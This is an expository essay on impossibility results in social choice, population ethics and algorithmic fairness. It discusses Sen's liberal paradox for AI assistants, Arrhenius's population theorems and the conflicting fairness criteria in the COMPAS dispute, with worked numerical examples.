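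This undermines the argument for narrow assistants. If the users of one assistant object to what another assistant tells its users, splitting a general assistant into several doesn't remove the conflict. If nobody objects, one adaptable assistant could serve them all. Sen's theorem is therefore not a reason to build narrow assistants, though there may be practical reasons to do so.

### An assistant with several users

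The paradox does fit an assistant whose users care about each other's choices. Suppose a couple, Ana and Ben, share an assistant that can give one free place on a diet programme to either of them.

Ana thinks the diet is unhealthy and would prefer that neither of them followed it. If one of them must, she would rather do it herself, because Ben has overdone diets before. Ben thinks Ana would benefit more than he would, but he would rather take the place himself than let it go unused. They rank the options as Prude and Lewd do, but without malice. If the assistant lets each of them decide about their own diet, Ben gets the place, though both would prefer Ana to have it. If it acts on the preference they share, it enrols Ana in the programme even though she would prefer that nobody followed it.

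The assistant can offer Ana the place first and tell her that Ben will take it if she declines, which is better than inferring that she has waived her right. She then accepts for her own reasons, and nobody has to overrule her. This depends on the order of the offers and requires the assistant to tell Ana what Ben intends to do, which he may not want.

More accurate information about welfare would not settle the matter. Sen argued that interpersonal comparisons of welfare, which help with Arrow's theorem, cannot satisfactorily resolve the liberal paradox. Ana has a claim to decide what she eats because it is her diet, and that claim doesn't weaken because Ben feels strongly about it. Suzumura disputed Sen's pessimism and proved that liberty and unanimity are compatible if people may exercise their rights only within limits set by a principle of justice that gives priority to the worst off.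 But Ana's right to control her diet would then depend on how well off she and Ben are, so it would be weaker than the right Sen described.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives training methods that maximise total welfare subject to various constraints, such as a limit on how much harm any individual or group may suffer. It applies them to real people's preferences on subjects including kidney allocation, charitable food distribution and AI answers. A limit on harm can protect people from large losses, but it doesn't give them control over any decision. Suppose harm means a loss of welfare, and welfare follows people's preferences. Ana and Ben both prefer Ana taking the place to Ben taking it, so if giving it to Ben stays within the limits, giving it to Ana does too, and total welfare is higher. The method would therefore never give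 the place to Ben. It must either enrol Ana, overriding her wish that nobody follow the diet, or leave the place empty, overriding Ben's wish to use it.

### An assistant with one user

Worries about paternalism usually concern one person. For instance, a user wants to stop taking a prescribed drug, and the assistant's developer has good reason to think that she will be worse off without it. This conflict between her autonomy and her welfare is not a case of Sen's paradox, which requires at least two people who each have the right to decide something.

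But Sen's theorem requires two people with protected choices, and here only the user has one. A single user's preference is automatically unanimous, so an assistant that does what she wants satisfies both liberty and unanimity. Counting the developer as a second person doesn't create the paradox, because he has no protected choice of his own, and he and the user disagree about the drug, so unanimity doesn't apply to it.

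The conflict comes from requiring the assistant to choose whatever is better for the user, a condition that is not in Sen's theorem. This requirement contradicts the user's right to choose whenever she prefers the worse of two options. The contradiction doesn't depend on a third option or a cycle, and none of the replies about meddlesome preferences apply. The relevant questions are how reliable the developer's estimate of her welfare is, whether she understands the risk, and whether her welfare gives anyone a reason to overrule her even if the estimate is right.

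One way to get Sen's structure from a single user is to treat her as a different person on different days. Suppose she has a report due. On Friday, she would most like never to write it, but she would rather write it that evening than lose her Saturday. On Saturday, she wishes she had written it on Friday, but she would still rather write it late than not at all. If she is decisive each day over whether to write it then or never, on Friday she chooses never to write it, and on Saturday she chooses to write it. But on both days she prefers writing it on Friday to writing it on Saturday.

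Not everyone will accept that Friday's user and Saturday's user have rights against each other. If the two do have such rights, the assistant can still help without overruling either of them. It can tell the user on Friday that she will end up writing the report on Saturday if she leaves it.

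## Impossibility theorems in population ethics

Arrow's and Sen's theorems take a fixed group of people and combine their preferences. In population ethics, we can't combine the preferences of everyone affected, because some of them will exist only if we choose a particular outcome, so the theorems start from how well each life goes for the person living it. They also allow much more information about welfare than Arrow's theorem does. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) notes that the standard remedy for Arrow's theorem is to compare different people's welfare, and that his own theorem holds even if we can make all such comparisons exactly.

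In the examples below, a life with zero welfare is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and a life with welfare above zero is worth living. The numbers make the examples easier to follow, but the theorems require little more than a ranking of lives from better to worse.

### Total, average and critical-level views

The *total view* ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, and the *average view* divides that sum by the number of people. The *critical-level view* subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before summing the results. If the amount is 5, an extra person improves the world only if her welfare is above 5.

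| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 950 |
| 2,000 people at 1 | 2,000 | 1 | −8,000 |
| 10 people at 100 and one at −50 | 950 | 86.4 | 895 |
| 10 people at 100 and 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 12.7 | 850 |

The total view ranks 2,000 people at welfare level 1 above 10 people at level 100. More generally, it implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better, much larger one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. Derek Parfit named this result the *Repugnant Conclusion* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to Arrhenius (2021), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, a life barely worth living could contain just enough ecstasy to outweigh its agony, or its only pleasures could be on the level of potatoes and Muzak. He adds that Henry Sidgwick had noticed by 1874 that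 the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

The other two views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion here, but they give strange results when people are added to an existing population. Adding one person at −50, whose life is full of suffering, lowers the average to 86.4. Adding 100 people at 4, who all have lives worth living, lowers it to 12.7. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the suffering person, an example of the *Sadistic Conclusion*. The same is true on the critical-level view, by 895 to 850, because each person at 4 counts as a loss of 1.

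The problem is worse for the average view. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019), which uses these theorems to argue for uncertain objectives in AI systems, points out that the rejected newcomers can be almost as well off as everybody else. For instance, adding 400 people at 86 lowers the average to 86.34, while adding the one person at −50 lowers it only to 86.36, so the average view prefers adding the one person.

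On the critical-level view, only lives between 0 and 5 cause this problem. A lower critical level would shrink the range, but it would also make the Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid. Even at a level of 5, 951 people at 6 outrank 10 people at 100, so the view needs lives at 6 to be comfortably good. (Some philosophers replace the single level with a range, which leaves many populations incomparable.)

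### The mere addition paradox

Parfit's *mere addition paradox*, from the same book, leads towards the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming the total view. It starts with a world of 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 100. A second world contains the same people at the same welfare, plus another 1,000 people with a welfare of 50, who live on a continent that the first group never discovers. The added people have lives well worth living and affect nobody else, so it is hard to see how their existence could make the world worse.

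In a third possible world, all 2,000 people are at 80. Compared with the second world, the better-off people have lost 20 each and the others have gained 30 each, so the third world seems better because it has more equality and more welfare. If so, it can't be worse than the first world. Otherwise the first world would also be better than the second, and adding the undiscovered continent would have made things worse.

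Preferring 2,000 people at welfare level 80 to 1,000 at 100 is not repugnant. But if the second continent is enormous and life there is barely worth living, equalising welfare gives an enormous population whose lives are all barely worth living. By the same reasoning, this population is no worse than the original 1,000 people at 100.

An egalitarian can reply that adding the second continent makes the world worse because it creates inequality. Arrhenius accepts that there are good reasons to reject mere addition, and his version uses a weaker condition in which the original people also become better off. An egalitarian can still object, but only by claiming that the new inequality outweighs a benefit to everyone in the original population.

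### A theorem with four conditions

Arrhenius turned the paradox into a theorem. No ranking of populations can meet all of these conditions:

1. Quality: there is at least one population, with everyone at the same very high level, that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
2. Inequality Aversion: take any three welfare levels and any number of people at the highest. There is some larger number of people at the lowest level such that moving both groups to the middle level would be at least as good.
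3. Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
4. Dominance Addition: adding people with lives worth living, while making everyone else better off, does not make a population worse.

Four populations are enough for the proof.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
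| A-plus | The same 1,000 people at 101, and 100,000 more at 1 |
| B | All 101,000 people at 2 |
| C | 101,000 people at 3 |

C is better than B by Egalitarian Dominance. B is at least as good as A-plus by Inequality Aversion, since 100,000 people gain while 1,000 lose. A-plus is at least as good as A by Dominance Addition, and A is at least as good as C by Quality. By transitivity, C is better than itself, which is impossible.

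The proof doesn't depend on the specific numbers, because Quality guarantees that some population can serve as A, and Inequality Aversion guarantees that some number of extra people is enough. We choose A before the extra people, but Quality still applies because it covers low-welfare populations of every size. The proof doesn't need a complete ranking either. Dominance Addition requires only that A-plus is not worse than A, and the other three conditions imply that it is worse.

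Any three of the conditions are compatible. The total view violates only Quality, because it ranks C, with a total welfare of 303,000, above A, with 100,000. The average view violates only Dominance Addition, because it ranks A-plus, with an average just under 2, far below A. Ranking populations by the welfare of their best-off member violates only Inequality Aversion, and treating all populations as equally good violates only Egalitarian Dominance.

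Arrhenius defends Inequality Aversion against the objection that it lets 1,000 people lose nearly everything so that others can gain a single point each. He argues that the condition is much less egalitarian than its name suggests. It is compatible with a theory on which 100 people must rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10. It excludes only theories on which no number of gains to the worst off could make up for such a loss. He also derives it from a condition about small losses that is harder to reject.

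### Weaker conditions and the same contradiction

Arrhenius has proved six theorems of this kind. All six use Egalitarian Dominance, according to Teruji Thomas's summary in *Reconstructing Arrhenius*. The sixth, which Arrhenius considers the strongest, replaces the other conditions with these:

- Non-Elitism: if one of the best-off people suffers a slight loss, we can make up for it by raising some number of worse-off people to her new level.
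- General Non-Extreme Priority: however badly off someone is, we can make up for a slight loss to her by raising some number of people from very low positive welfare to very high welfare.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them.
- Weak Quality Addition: there is some number of terrible lives such that adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

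Weak Quality Addition replaces Quality. It excludes what Arrhenius calls the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, on which a population of excellent lives can be worse than a mixture of terrible lives and lives barely worth living. The total view implies this too, since it ranks 10 people at −100 and 2,001 people at 1 (a total of 1,001) above 10 people at 100 (a total of 1,000). Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion could still reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion, for example because they give more weight to suffering than to happiness.

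The proof again derives a cycle in which each population below is at least as good as the next, and the last is at least as good as the first.

| | Population | Condition that ranks it against the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 people at 100 and 10 at −100 | General Non-Extreme Priority |
| 2 | 10,000 at 100 and 10,010 at 3 | Weak Quality Addition |
| 3 | 10,020,000 at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance (3 is strictly better) |
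| 4 | 5,020,000 at 2 and 5,000,000 at 1 | Non-Elitism |
| 5 | 20,000 at 100 and 10,000,000 at 1 | Weak Non-Sadism |

Most of these comparisons combine many small ones. To get from population 2 to population 1, ten people must fall from 3 to −100, one point at a time. Under General Non-Extreme Priority, raising enough other people from 3 to 100 makes up for each one-point loss. To get from population 5 to population 4, the 20,000 people at 100 must fall to 2, also one point at a time. Everyone raised to 99 under Non-Elitism in the first round must then fall to 98 in the second, so the number of people involved can grow very quickly. The conditions guarantee only that some numbers will work, and these may be far larger than the ones in the table.

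The step from 2 to 3 is a little more complicated. Weak Quality Addition compares excellent lives with a mixture that includes some terrible ones, so we need General Non-Extreme Priority again to replace the mixture with lives at 3.

Weak Non-Sadism is a smaller improvement on mere addition than it seems. People who reject mere addition to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion already think that adding many mediocre lives can make an excellent population worse. They can consistently say that population 1, which is excellent apart from ten terrible lives, is better than population 5, but they then have to prefer adding ten people in agony to adding ten million who are glad to be alive.

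### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The simplest response is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion and give up Quality. The philosopher Michael Huemer defends this option, partly because he thinks our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. We can't picture the difference between a billion lives and a trillion, and we tend to treat a tiny benefit as nothing even when an enormous number of people receive it.

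This is a good reason to distrust the intuition behind Quality, but the other conditions rely on large numbers too. Under both Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority, some number of beneficiaries, perhaps an astronomical one, can make up for a loss. If we can't judge such numbers, our confidence in those conditions should also fall, though perhaps by less, because each application involves only a slight loss to one person.

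By the sixth theorem, defenders of this response must also accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion, or something close to it. This may be a smaller further commitment than it seems. Suppose ten people fall from 1 to −100 so that an enormous number of others can rise from 1 to 2. If that is an improvement, and the population at 1 was already better than a smaller one with excellent lives, then the resulting mixture of terrible lives and lives at 2 is also better than the smaller population. The second conclusion is therefore harder to accept than the first because it involves trading terrible losses for tiny gains. The conditions about slight losses already imply such trades in populations of a fixed size.

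Twenty-nine economists and philosophers held in a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), that a theory can be minimally adequate without avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. This is weaker than accepting the conclusion, since avoiding it could still count in a theory's favour. The theorems still hold, but if the statement is right, failing Quality is not enough by itself to rule out the total view.

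### Denying that small steps connect all lives

The sixth theorem depends on the assumption, which Arrhenius calls *Finite Fine-Grainedness*, that we can get from any welfare level to any other in a finite number of slight steps. Without this assumption, we could apply Non-Elitism to slight losses forever and never bring an excellent life down to a mediocre one.

The philosopher Roger Crisp gives an example that makes the assumption look doubtful. A soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who died at 77, or the life of an oyster that feels only mild pleasure but lives as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but many people feel that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

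A *lexical* view explains this by describing welfare with two numbers, one for higher goods such as love or autonomy and one for lower goods such as mild pleasure. We compare the higher goods first and use the lower ones only to break ties, much as we alphabetize words by their second letter only when their first letters match. If Haydn's life is (1, 0) and an oyster's life of $t$ days is $(0, t)$, Haydn is better off however large $t$ is. We can rank populations in the same way after adding up each kind of good separately.

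Treating Haydn's life as infinitely valuable would also rank it above every oyster life, but a one percent chance of Haydn's life would then have the same infinite expected value as a certainty of it. If two numbers represent value instead, a one percent chance of Haydn's life is worth only 0.01 in higher goods, so certainty is still better.

Thomas and the philosopher Erik Carlson pointed out that a view like this can meet all five conditions of the sixth theorem. It meets the conditions about slight losses because a slight loss never includes the loss of a higher good. But if people at 100 have higher goods and people at 2 do not, no series of slight losses connects the two levels, so Non-Elitism cannot connect populations 4 and 5. The lexical view does violate Inequality Aversion, which implies that enough oysters living 100 years instead of 99 could make up for losing Haydn. That implication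 is easy to reject, and Arrhenius's derivation of Inequality Aversion from Non-Elitism relies on the disputed assumption that a series of slight losses can connect such levels.

Arrhenius finds the assumption hard to deny, because we can always make a life slightly worse by shortening it by a minute or two or adding a minor pain. In another argument, he imagines a life with sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering. It has the same best things as an excellent life, but its overall welfare could be barely positive. If we add the suffering a second at a time, we seem to get a series of slight steps from the excellent life to the barely positive one.

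Defenders of lexical views can answer that one of those seconds makes a large difference. Carlson suggests that a little more pain might push someone past a threshold. Jacob Nebel suggests that it might matter a great deal whether a life is meaningful at all, even if meaning comes in degrees. We don't know enough about welfare to rule this out. But love and autonomy usually seem to fade gradually, and it is hard to believe that one extra second of pain could be so bad that no amount of mild pleasure could make up for it.

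### The theorem for uncertain outcomes

In 2021, the philosopher Elliott Thornley found a way to avoid the dispute about small steps in welfare by using small steps in probability instead. Even if no series of slight losses could reduce Haydn's life to the level of an oyster's, we can increase the risk of his having an oyster's life by as little as we like.

Thornley therefore ranks *prospects*, which assign probabilities to one or more populations, and replaces the slight losses in Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority with slight increases in the risk of a loss. Under his version of Non-Elitism, some tiny increase in one person's risk of dropping to the next level can be outweighed by raising some number of worse-off people to that level. The drop may be large, but the increase in risk can be as small as $10^{-100}$. A coin with that chance of landing heads, flipped a million times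 every millisecond since the Big Bang, would have had a chance of less than $10^{-73}$ of landing heads even once.

The original conditions follow by repetition. Suppose the increase in risk is $1/r$, and that benefits to $m$ oysters make up for it. Each application adds $1/r$ to Haydn's chance of an oyster's life and makes $m$ more oysters better off. After $r$ applications, Haydn is certain to have an oyster's life and $rm$ oysters are better off. By transitivity, this outcome is at least as good as the one we started with. Non-Elitism therefore holds even across the gap where it was supposed to fail, and the proof of the sixth theorem works again.

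A lexical view has to reject one of the new conditions. It implies that we should never accept even the slightest extra risk to a higher good for the sake of lower goods, however many people would enjoy them. That is much less plausible than refusing to trade Haydn's life for oysters when the outcome is certain. A defender could accept the first few increases in risk and refuse a later one, but would have to explain why an increase of $10^{-100}$ is unacceptable then if it was acceptable before.

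The original theorem still doesn't rule out the lexical view, because the theorem covers only choices between populations that are certain to exist. Thornley replies that we never face such choices. A minister deciding whether to make childcare cheaper can't know exactly who will be born under either policy, so a ranking that applies only when outcomes are certain would be no use to her.

### Giving up transitivity

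All these proofs join several comparisons into a cycle and use transitivity to get a contradiction. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that "better than" is not transitive. If they are right, we could accept every comparison in the cycle, just as Condorcet's voters accept every majority decision in theirs.

Some philosophers, including John Broome, reply that transitivity is part of what "better" means. This doesn't settle much, because a critic could talk instead about what we have most reason to prefer. Intransitive preferences also raise a practical problem. Suppose someone strictly prefers A-plus to A, B to A-plus, C to B and A to C. If she will pay a little to exchange each option for one she prefers, she can start with A, pay for four exchanges and end up with A again.

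Arrhenius's *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* gives a more direct reply, arguing that the theorems don't need transitivity. If we restate the conditions as claims about what we ought to choose, the result is a moral dilemma in which every available action is wrong, instead of a contradictory ranking. Someone who gives up transitivity can keep all the comparisons, but still has no acceptable choice when all the populations in the cycle are available at once.

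## Incompatible criteria of algorithmic fairness

The conflict between fairness criteria became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), bases each defendant's score on a questionnaire that covers matters such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race. Scores run from 1 to 10, and judges can consult them when deciding whether to release someone before trial.

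In May 2016, the news outlet ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its main evidence was that, among defendants with no new arrest in the next two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labeled "high risk" (Green 2022, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*). Among those who did have a new arrest, white defendants were more likely to have been labeled low risk. Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same thing for both races, since Black and white defendants with the same score had new arrests at about the same rate.

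*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) points out that the two sides disagreed about which statistics measure bias, not really about the data. A similar argument had already occurred over educational and employment tests. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair test and found that the definitions could not all hold at once.

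### One score and two groups

Suppose a tool estimates everyone's risk as either 0.6 or 0.1, and groups A and B have 1,000 members each. The outcome it predicts is a new arrest, which is not the same as a new crime because it also depends on whom the police arrest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6 | 800 people, 480 with the outcome | 200 people, 120 with the outcome |
| Score 0.1 | 200 people, 20 with the outcome | 800 people, 80 with the outcome |
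| Base rate | 50% | 20% |

The score is calibrated in both groups, because 60 percent of people scored 0.6 have the outcome and 10 percent of people scored 0.1 do. Suppose a court flags everyone scored 0.6 as high risk. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the court flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses.

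| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 480 of 800 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 320 of 500 = 64% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 500 = 4% | 80 of 200 = 40% |

Northpointe's defence holds here, since a flag means the same thing in both groups. ProPublica's complaint also holds, because people who won't be arrested again are more than six times as likely to be flagged if they belong to group A, even though the court applies the same cutoff to everyone.

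The court could equalise the error rates by drawing lots. In group A it would flag 625 of the 800 people at 0.6. In group B it would flag 190 of the 200 people at 0.6 and 360 of the 800 at 0.1. On average, both groups would then have a false positive rate of 50 percent and a false negative rate of 25 percent. But precision in group B would fall to 27 percent, and the court would make 825 mistakes instead of 500. (Flagging nobody would also equalise the error rates, with only 700 mistakes.) The court would also flag people at 0.1 in group B but never in group A. Green notes that antidiscrimination law often prohibits setting different risk thresholds for different races.

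### Chouldechova's identity

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an equation in 2017 that explains why the numbers can't all match. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value (precision), FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate.

In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ have the outcome, and the court flags $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$ of them. It also flags $\text{FPR}\,(1-p)N$ people without the outcome. By the definition of precision, the second number divided by the first is $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Solving for the false positive rate gives

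$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

The right-hand side is 1 × 2/3 × 0.96 = 0.64 for group A and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.10 for group B, matching the table.

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ between them. With base rates of 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, that factor is 1 for A and 1/4 for B, so the false positive rate in group A must be four times the rate in group B. This holds unless the court never flags anyone without the outcome or never flags anyone with it.

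The identity applies to any yes-or-no decision, whether a person or an algorithm makes it. The decisions of a judge who has never seen a risk score also have a precision and two error rates, which must satisfy the same equation.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result, also published in 2017, for scores instead of flags. They considered three conditions:

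1. Calibration within groups, which holds in the example.
2. Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are the equivalent for scores of equal error rates for flags. In the example, people with the outcome have an average score of 0.58 in group A and 0.40 in group B, and people without it average 0.42 and 0.15, so both conditions fail.

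By the theorem, the three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. To see why, let $x$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $y$ the average score of people without it. By the balance conditions, $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate, so in the example we need

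$$0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2.$$

The only solution is $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with the outcome must have a score of 1 and everyone without it a score of 0. For other base rates $p_a$ and $p_b$, subtracting one equation from the other gives $(p_a - p_b)(x - y) = p_a - p_b$. If the base rates differ, $x - y$ must be 1, so the score is again perfect. If they are equal, the two equations are the same and have other solutions.

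Neither exception came close to holding for COMPAS. Raghavan reports that measured reoffending rates differed between Black and white defendants. By Northpointe's own analysis, the tool had an area under the curve of about 0.7, meaning that a randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant without one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The conflict also persists, in a weaker form, when the conditions hold only approximately.

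### Any two of three criteria

Smola and Smola prove a broader result about three criteria that cover most of the ones in use.

- *Independence of group*: the scores have the same distribution in both groups. (Researchers usually call this "independence", but it has nothing to do with Arrow's condition.)
- *Separation*: the scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the outcome, and also among people without it. Equal error rates are a case of this.
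- *Sufficiency*: people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in both groups. Calibration also requires that rate to equal the score.

If base rates differ, any two of these criteria conflict. The proofs all use the law of total expectation, which here means that a group's average is the weighted mean of the average for people with the outcome and the average for people without it, with weights proportional to the number of people in each category.

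Independence and sufficiency can both hold only if the two groups have the same base rate, the share of people who have the outcome. Independence requires the distribution of scores to be the same in both groups. Sufficiency requires people with the same score to have the outcome at the same rate in both groups. A group's base rate is the average of these rates, weighted by the share of its members with each score. If both criteria hold, the rates and the weights are the same in both groups, so the base rates must be equal.

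Only perfect prediction can satisfy both separation and sufficiency. The same replacement gives a calibrated score, and separation guarantees that this score meets both balance conditions. The proof in the last section then applies.

When two groups have different base rates, a score can satisfy both independence and separation only if it is useless for predicting the outcome. Suppose the base rates are 50 and 20 percent. Let $q_1$ be the share of people with the outcome who receive a particular score, and $q_0$ the share of people without the outcome who receive that score. Under separation, each share is the same in both groups. Under independence, the score is equally common in both groups, so $0.5q_1 + 0.5q_0 = 0.2q_1 + 0.8q_0$, which gives $q_1 = q_0$. People with and without the outcome are therefore equally likely to receive any given score.

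*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that meets both criteria. A third of the applicants who are experienced workers will repay a mortgage on time, compared with a tenth of the younger ones. The bank preselects 30 percent of the applicants in each group, and the error rates are also equal across groups. But it selects 30 percent of the people who will repay and 30 percent of those who won't, so its selection is no better than random. This worries Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak because many legal and professional frameworks check only whether selection rates are equal, which an auditor can do without knowing who would have repaid.

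### No finite checklist certifies fairness

Smola and Smola argue that no finite list of criteria, however well chosen, is enough to declare a system fair. They treat each criterion as a requirement that some number, computed from each person's data, has the same average in both groups. For example, the selection rate is the average of a number that is 1 for each person selected and 0 for everyone else.

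For example, suppose the data are the number of previous arrests and the checklist requires equal averages. If everyone in one group has one arrest, while half the other group has none and half has two, the groups pass. But they differ in the share of people with any arrests. We can add that share to the checklist, but other pairs of groups will pass both tests and still differ. In one group, half the people have no arrests and half have two. In the other, half have none, a quarter have one and a quarter have three. The averages and the shares with any arrests are equal, but only the second group contains people with three arrests.

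First, we can represent the difference between the two groups' data as a vector and each criterion as a direction. A criterion holds when its direction is at right angles to the difference. A nonzero difference is not at right angles to itself, so the criterion given by its own direction fails. Second, for any list of $m$ criteria, there are two groups whose data differ but that satisfy every criterion on the list. If we sort people into $m + 2$ types, a change in the share of each type must satisfy $m$ equations to leave the criteria unaffected, and one more to keep the total at 100 percent. There are more unknowns than equations, so some nonzero change always satisfies them all.

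This requires data that can take infinitely many values. If only $d$ values are possible, $d - 1$ suitable criteria can be enough to prove that the groups are the same. In practice, a short list can also capture most of a difference between groups. In the COMPAS data, two criteria captured about 90 percent of it by one measure.

The larger problem is that the theorem is about whether two groups have identical data, which is not what most people mean by fairness. By that standard, even a difference in shoe size would count as a failed criterion. Smola and Smola acknowledge in an appendix that whether a difference matters depends on the application. They prove that a finite number of averages cannot show that two groups are alike, but to draw a conclusion about fairness from this, we need to know which differences are unfair.

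A simpler example shows that a tool can pass a fairness test without being fair. If the predicted outcome occurs for 50% of group A and 20% of group B, a tool that scores everyone in A at 0.5 and everyone in B at 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores depend only on group membership.

### Hedden's coins

Meeting a statistical criterion may not be enough to make a score fair. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden lists eleven criteria from the literature and argues that none of them, except perhaps calibration, is even necessary for fairness.

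In his argument, people in two rooms each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that chance as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no algorithm could predict better, so it seems fair. Suppose 12 people in room A have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have a 0.6 chance and 10 have a 0.4 chance. We expect 10 heads in each room, so the base rates are equal.

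| Expected result | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people who toss heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The scores are calibrated, but every comparison in the table is unequal, and the scores also violate the remaining criteria on Hedden's list. The impossibility theorems don't explain this, because they apply only when base rates differ. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the criteria together, but even the best possible predictions may not meet them.

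If someone in room B complained about the higher error rate, we could answer that moving to room A would not change the prediction about them, since it depends only on their coin. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, though they may be some evidence of unfairness.

Raghavan describes another argument for this conclusion, from Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel. Error rates depend on people who are far from the cutoff. Suppose the police start arresting harmless members of group A, and 1,000 people with no risk of rearrest join the 1,000 in the example. The false positive rate falls from 64 percent to 21 percent, because the same 320 mistakes are now spread over 1,500 people instead of 500. A county could improve its figures this way without treating any of the original defendants better.

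### Replies to Hedden

*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with three colleagues. It notes that Hedden's algorithm predicts each toss from that person's own coin, whereas most machine learning predicts what someone will do from the behaviour of similar people.

A defendant's risk score of 0.6 is unlike a coin's 60 percent chance of heads. Of the 800 people in group A with that score, perhaps 480 were almost certain to be rearrested and 320 almost certain not to be, and better questions would have distinguished them. Nobody can improve on Hedden's algorithm, but a developer whose tool makes many more mistakes about one group may have asked the wrong questions. Raghavan quotes an argument that limits on error-rate gaps give developers a reason to collect better data. Hedden can accept this, since he allows that a gap may be evidence of unfairness.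 It is still a good reason to measure error rates, even if fairness does not require them to be equal.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects to the emphasis on calibration because she thinks calibration concerns what we should believe, while fairness concerns what we do. She recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, because a difference between the groups suggests that the decision-maker weighs the two mistakes differently for each group. But this measure can mislead too. The court in the two-group example makes 320 false positives and 20 false negatives in group A, and 80 of each in group B. The ratios are 16 and 1, even though the court treats everyone with the same score alike.

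Calibration may not be necessary either. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and asks why algorithms should be different. According to Raghavan's summary of Loi and Heitz's *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), whether fairness requires calibration depends on whether one group ends up worse off than another as a result. Some philosophers have proposed weaker versions of calibration that are compatible with equal error rates.

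Calibration also depends on which groups we check. A score can be calibrated for women and for Black defendants but not for Black women. Only a score that predicted every outcome perfectly could be calibrated for every possible group, because one of those groups consists of everyone who will be arrested again, and each of its members would need a score of 1. Everyone else would likewise need a score of 0.

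Race also differs from room assignment because being in room A has no effect on anyone's coin, while being Black in the United States can affect where someone lives, what work they find and how often the police stop them. These affect the answers on the questionnaire, so a Black defendant's score might have been different if he had been white. The eleven criteria can't be used to decide whether this makes the score unfair or only the circumstances it reflects, because that is a question about causes.

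### Green's substantive fairness

Green thinks both sides of the COMPAS dispute defined fairness too narrowly. He calls their approach *formal* because they considered only how a decision treats people when it is made. He proposes *substantive* algorithmic fairness, which also covers why the groups differ before the decision and what happens to people afterwards.

Green's best argument is about perfect prediction, the second exception to the theorem. A perfect tool would satisfy separation and sufficiency, but in the two-group example it would still flag 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. If the gap in base rates results from past and present discrimination, as he argues it does for Black and white Americans, the court would detain people partly because of the effects of injustice, even though the tool made no errors. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category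 Error?*, similarly holds that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people".

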